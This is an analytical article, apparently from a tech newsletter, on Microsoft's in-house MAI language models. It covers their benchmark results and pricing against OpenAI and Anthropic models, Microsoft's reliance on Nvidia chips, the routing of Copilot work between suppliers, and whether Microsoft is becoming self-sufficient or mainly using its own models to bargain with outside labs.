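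Suleyman said MAI-Base-2 was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most methods in modern AI use intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. On that view, MAI-Base-2 already gives Microsoft most of what it needs.

Some evidence suggests that the rest matters a good deal. Ivanov studied reasoning models with public weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, later ones scored higher. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best open models gained 10 points in a year, models with equally good bases would gain about five, mainly through better post-training.

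A base model about as good as OpenAI's doesn't guarantee Microsoft a finished model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft is doing its post-training several months later than OpenAI did, and can use whatever the field has learned since. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily carries over to closed models like these. Still, it makes the forecast more believable, because Microsoft only has to reach a level that OpenAI reached in July.

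### How Microsoft's earlier figures have held up

MAI-Thinking-1 has been public since August, so outsiders can check the scores Microsoft AI published in June. The best check would be to rerun the same tests, especially AIME 2025, SWE-Bench Pro and LiveCodeBench v6 (where Microsoft AI reported 87.7%). Results on other tests can only suggest whether the model's rough standing against other models is right.

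MAI-Thinking-1 scored 4.8% on one Surge AI leaderboard, below Claude Opus 4.5 (11.2%), Kimi K2.6 (7.2%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (5.6%). In June, Microsoft had compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than Opus 4.5.

This poor result is consistent with Microsoft's figures from June, which had MAI-Thinking-1 behind Kimi K2.6 on every test for which Microsoft listed both. The differences at the bottom of the leaderboard may also amount to only a few tasks. All the scores there are multiples of 0.8%, which would fit a test of 125 tasks, and in that case Kimi solved nine and MAI-Thinking-1 six. The result suggests that strong scores in mathematics and coding carried over poorly to work Microsoft had not trained the model for.

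MAI-Code-2, a newer Microsoft model for programming, shows a hint of the same pattern. Microsoft puts its performance at 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) covers the model's scores on the MSBench test but also describes a "cliff" on another test, SWE-Atlas.

The most useful check so far is of the base models, which Microsoft measured in November on OpenAI's evaluation set. Faisal reported that the two companies' models divide text into the same tokens, so their scores are directly comparable.

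MAI-Base-1 scored 0.878 there, and MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819. The newer model thus gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on average (geometric mean). This confirms that Microsoft made progress between its two base models. But Suleyman's claims about OpenAI were more modest on a test that Microsoft had not chosen, and the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 still rests on a set of tests that Microsoft put together.

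## How far Rocket and MAI-Base-2 free Microsoft from outside labs

Microsoft has not yet released the model that passed Claude Opus 4.8, so its customers still use other models. In Copilot, most of those come from OpenAI and Anthropic. As of December 2026, Microsoft can train a large model without another AI lab's help, but it depends on other labs for much of what it sells.

### Data and tokens

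Microsoft's training text does not come from other AI labs. According to the model card for MAI-Thinking-1, which The Stack quoted, Microsoft processes all its sources in-house and uses no ready-made open datasets for pre-training.

Other people still own most of that text. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* notes that Microsoft used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that courts have not settled whether AI companies may train on it. Other AI companies use it too, so a ruling against the practice would hurt them as well as Microsoft.

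MAI-Base-1 also uses OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, which splits text into words and word fragments (tokens) from a fixed list of about 200,000. MAI-Base-2 apparently uses it too, since Faisal reported that Microsoft's and OpenAI's models divide text into the same tokens. OpenAI has published the tokenizer for anyone to use, so Microsoft doesn't need OpenAI's permission to keep using it.

### The base model and Rocket

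Microsoft owns the weights of MAI-Base-2 and can change them, run them anywhere or license them to others. Several of the methods behind the model, such as Muon and GRPO, came from published research that any company can use.

It is harder to tell how much Microsoft learned from OpenAI in private. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gives it access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, and Suleyman drew on technical information about OpenAI's models when he compared them with MAI-Base-2. Microsoft's promise not to distill other companies' models covers the models' outputs but does not rule out learning from a partner's methods, and outsiders can't check whether Microsoft did so.

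Rocket is Microsoft's own software, although in June it relied on the open-source programs SGLang and Ray. If either project stopped or changed in ways Microsoft disliked, Microsoft could maintain its own copy. That would take engineers' time but would not stop a training run.

### Chips

Microsoft depends much more on Nvidia. It pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on Nvidia's GB200 GPUs and ran its largest reinforcement-learning job before June on Nvidia's GB300s.

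Microsoft designs its own chip, Maia 200, introduced in January 2026. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes the chip as an "AI accelerator built for inference", which means running a finished model rather than training one. According to The Stack, Microsoft designed its Maia chips for the OpenAI partnership and can now reuse them for its own models. Reusing them could make MAI models cheaper to offer, but it doesn't replace the Nvidia chips that train those models.

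In principle, an inference chip could also do much of the work in reinforcement learning, since 84% of the GPUs in the June job were generating answers. But if Maia chips generated the answers and Nvidia chips ran the learner, the chips would probably round numbers differently, and Microsoft built Rocket partly to keep such differences small. MiniMax has trained a model of similar size on chips from several makers, so the problem is probably solvable.

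Microsoft's own research also competes with its customers for chips. In a June interview that 卜 reported on in *微软CEO深度访谈*, Nadella said that Microsoft divides scarce computing capacity among large cloud customers, its own applications and internal research, and that it had turned down new AI labs that wanted to rent GPUs. Azure can't rent out the GPUs that train MAI-Base-2, so training independently costs Microsoft revenue as well as money for hardware.

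### The models inside Copilot, GitHub and Foundry

The Copilot in Microsoft's office software runs mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised an October report from The Information on how this came about. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying for Anthropic's models, although Microsoft could use OpenAI's at no extra cost. He persuaded Nadella with demonstrations where Anthropic's models did better at math in Excel and made better-looking slides.

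Copilot's "agent mode", which handles longer tasks, uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In recent months Lamanna has moved more of this work back to OpenAI, because its models have caught up with Anthropic's and Microsoft can run them for free. Microsoft has also built a router, based on its own language model, that picks the cheapest model able to do each task well. Most Office users let the router choose, so Microsoft can move their work from one supplier to another without asking them to change anything.

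Microsoft's own models did little of the work in Excel and Outlook in July, when The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that they handled tens of thousands of requests a week. Even 90,000 a week would be less than one request for every 300 of the 30 million corporate users Copilot had by October. According to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft used its own models where they were cheaper or made it easier to meet rules about where data must stay.

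The share has probably grown since then. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026), Microsoft has adapted one of its November models into MAI Work Flash, which serves Microsoft 365 products and Fabric IQ, a service that gives AI agents information about a customer's business.

Developers can choose which model to use in GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant. In June Microsoft was making its small MAI-Code-1-Flash the default. On 17 November GitHub (2026) added the newer MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, along with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Free and student accounts get Code 2 Flash but not Code 2. A cheap model is especially useful for these accounts because they bring in little or no money.

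Foundry, the platform for developers, also sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Microsoft's own.

### What Microsoft pays

Parekh reported that, at the current rate, Microsoft's bill for the Anthropic models in Copilot will exceed $2 billion a year. That is about $67 a year for each corporate user. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft's goal is to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost," according to Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models*.

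Microsoft pays much less for OpenAI's models. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue in April, and its licence runs until 2032. Running the models still takes chips and electricity, so "free" means only that Microsoft pays no extra fee. IT之家's *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, describes the access as discounted and says the period in which Microsoft can count on it is running out.

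Microsoft therefore has more to gain from replacing Claude than from replacing GPT. It saves Anthropic's fee when it moves a request from Claude to its own model, but only the difference in running costs when it moves one from GPT.

### The seven Ignite models

Microsoft released seven models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) names MAI Code 2, MAI Cyber 2 Flash for security work, MAI Image 2.7, MAI Realtime 1 and MAI Decision 1.1. Code 2 Flash is another of the seven.

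Microsoft AI compared three of its own models with its suppliers' models. The two coding models are on sale at half price, so the last column shows how they would compare at full price if rivals kept their prices the same.

| Microsoft's model | Compared with | Quality | Cost now | Cost at full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | about 40% | about 80% |
| Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% | about 10% |
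| Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | at least equal | 65% | 130% |
| Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | at least equal | 20% | 40% |
| Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | higher | under 2% | – |

Aleinikov reports that the Code 2 promotion ends on 17 May 2027, when the price will rise from $0.50 to $1 per million input tokens and from $2.50 to $5 per million output tokens. At full price, Code 2 would be only slightly cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Code 2 Flash would cost more than GPT-6 Luna. Code 2 Flash scores higher than Luna, however, averaging 61.0% to Luna's 55.1% on three tests, according to 吴 (2026) in *微软编程 AI 模型*. The savings over Anthropic's models would remain large.

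The 96% is an average of four programming tests on which the two models' strengths differ. Aleinikov lists the scores:

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Microsoft's model won two of the tests but was far behind on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov associates with complex work across a whole codebase. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that it has not yet tuned the model for fundamental science or very long agent tasks.

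Microsoft ran all the models in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, without letting them delegate work to other agents. This is a fair test of which model to choose in GitHub Copilot, but rival models might do better in their makers' own tools. When Aleinikov reviewed Code 2 two days after its release, Artificial Analysis had not yet listed it.

It is unclear whether any of the seven models comes from MAI-Base-2. Nadella's post about Rocket lists MAI-Base-2, Rocket and the seven models as separate examples of progress, without saying that one led to another. Microsoft would have had little time to build the models from MAI-Base-2, since pre-training ended no more than about ten weeks before Ignite. But GitHub says the new coding models can process images. MAI-Base-1 trained on text and code, so Microsoft either added vision later or started from a different base model, possibly MAI-Base-2,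 which learned from images throughout pre-training.

Rocket is more likely to have been used to train the Ignite models, because Microsoft AI had already used it to train MAI-Thinking-1, including on coding tasks. But Microsoft has not linked Rocket to the Ignite models either. The Ignite models are good evidence that Microsoft can replace outside models for some work, but weak evidence of what MAI-Base-2 can do.

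### "Outcome per dollar is the frontier"

In his post about Rocket, Nadella used this phrase to mean that Microsoft should judge AI by the useful results a customer gets for the money. He listed cheaper pre-training, long reinforcement-learning runs and models that use fewer tokens as ways to improve those results. He also argued that building models and products together would let Microsoft pass the gains on to customers while staying open to other companies' models.

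Claessens (2026) reported in *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient à avoir* that Nadella would accept models six months behind the competition at a fraction of the price. In June, Suleyman had promised to keep developers "building at the absolute frontier". Microsoft can do both only if it keeps selling other companies' best models.

A simple measure of outcome per dollar is the average cost of a task divided by the share of tasks the model completes, which gives the cost of one success. Using the task costs that 吴 reported:

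| Model | Cost per task | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, half price | $0.31 | 63.2% | $0.49 |
| MAI Code 2, full price | $0.62 | 63.2% | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.76 | 64.1% | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.31 | 65.3% | $9.66 |

On this measure, Microsoft's model wins easily against Opus. But the measure treats a failure as costing nothing beyond the price of the attempt, and in practice someone has to notice the failure and fix it. The more expensive model is worth buying if:

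> cost of a failure > extra cost per task ÷ extra success rate

At current prices, Opus costs about $6.00 more per task and succeeds 2.1 percentage points more often on average, so a failure would have to cost more than $6.00 ÷ 0.021 = $286 to justify using Opus. On tasks like those in SWE-Atlas, the gap is 14.4 points and the threshold falls to about $42, assuming the average costs also apply there. A programmer's time can cost that much in less than an hour. Doubling the price of Code 2 hardly changes either threshold.

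Nadella's argument is therefore strong for routine work, where cheap models succeed nearly as often as expensive ones and mistakes are easy to fix. It is much weaker for difficult work, and Microsoft has good reason to keep Claude available for that.

The Decoder raised a different objection, that customers on a fixed subscription might get weaker AI for the same money while Microsoft keeps the savings. It suggested that Microsoft could make its own models the default and charge extra for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nadella said in a June interview that software would move to a mix of subscriptions and usage charges. Customers could then benefit directly from cheaper models, but they would also see the full price of better ones.

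### Frontier Tuning

Frontier Tuning is a service that trains a private version of an MAI model on a customer's work. The Stack describes it as reinforcement learning with data from Microsoft 365 and Fabric, Microsoft's data platform, along with feedback on the model once it is in use. The customer's data improves only that customer's version.

Suppose a food company wants a model to check supplier contracts. It could provide 2,000 old contracts and the problems its lawyers found in them. The model would review each contract several times, a grader would compare the reviews with the lawyers' findings, and the learner would make the better reviews more probable. MAI-Thinking-1 learned mathematics through the same loop, but here the questions and answers would come from the company's past work.

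The loop needs direct access to the model, because the learner has to compute the probability of each token and then change the weights. A company that only receives Claude's answers through an API can do neither. Anthropic or OpenAI could offer to tune a model for Microsoft, but that lab would decide which models and methods were available and what they cost. Microsoft could also use a model with public weights, as it did with DeepSeek-R1, but it would still depend on another developer for the next version.

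Microsoft also needs training software it can adapt to each customer's data and graders. Nadella reportedly said he wanted a shared system in which every company has its own "hill-climbing machine". The Stack notes that Microsoft uses "hill climbing" to describe both the tuning service and how it built its own models. A single customer's job would need far fewer GPUs than a run on MAI-Base-2, but what Microsoft learns about grading and stable training should be useful for both.

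In early results, a tuned MAI model matched GPT-5.4 on some Excel requests and was ten times as cost-efficient. Microsoft reported the same tenfold advantage over GPT-5.5 for models tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey and the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes. These comparisons are between specialized models and general ones, so much of the gain may come from the tuning. A small model from another lab might have done as well after the same training.

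Frontier Tuning also makes customers more dependent on Microsoft. A company that has spent months improving its own version of an MAI model can't easily move that work to Claude or GPT.

### A self-sufficient lab or a better negotiator?

Aleinikov thinks Microsoft, like Google, now owns a complete set of AI technology, from chips to products. There is a good case for this. Fifteen months before Ignite, Microsoft had only just shown its first foundation model trained entirely in-house, which ranked 13th on LMArena. It now has a large base model, the software to train it further, and products that can reach millions of users. If the finished version of MAI-Base-2 is good at long agent tasks, Microsoft could start replacing Claude in the part of Copilot where Claude has been most useful.

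SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, thinks Microsoft is hedging rather than breaking with outside labs, since it is building its own models while selling its rivals' models and holding stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so it also profits when OpenAI does well. In *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place*, published in June, Constellation Research approved of Microsoft's approach but said the company was still catching up in foundation models.

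For now, the second view fits Microsoft's products better. Microsoft's own models save it the most money on simple, frequent tasks and put pressure on Anthropic's prices. If Anthropic tried to double its prices, the router could send routine programming to Code 2 with little loss of quality. Anthropic would have more bargaining power on work like SWE-Atlas, where switching would cause many more failures.

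Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's models until 2032, so MAI-Base-2 does not need to match them immediately. Before the licence ends, Microsoft needs either a good replacement or an alternative strong enough to help it negotiate a new licence on good terms.

A fall in Microsoft's payments to Anthropic would be only partial evidence of self-sufficiency, because by October Microsoft was already shifting agent work from Claude to OpenAI.
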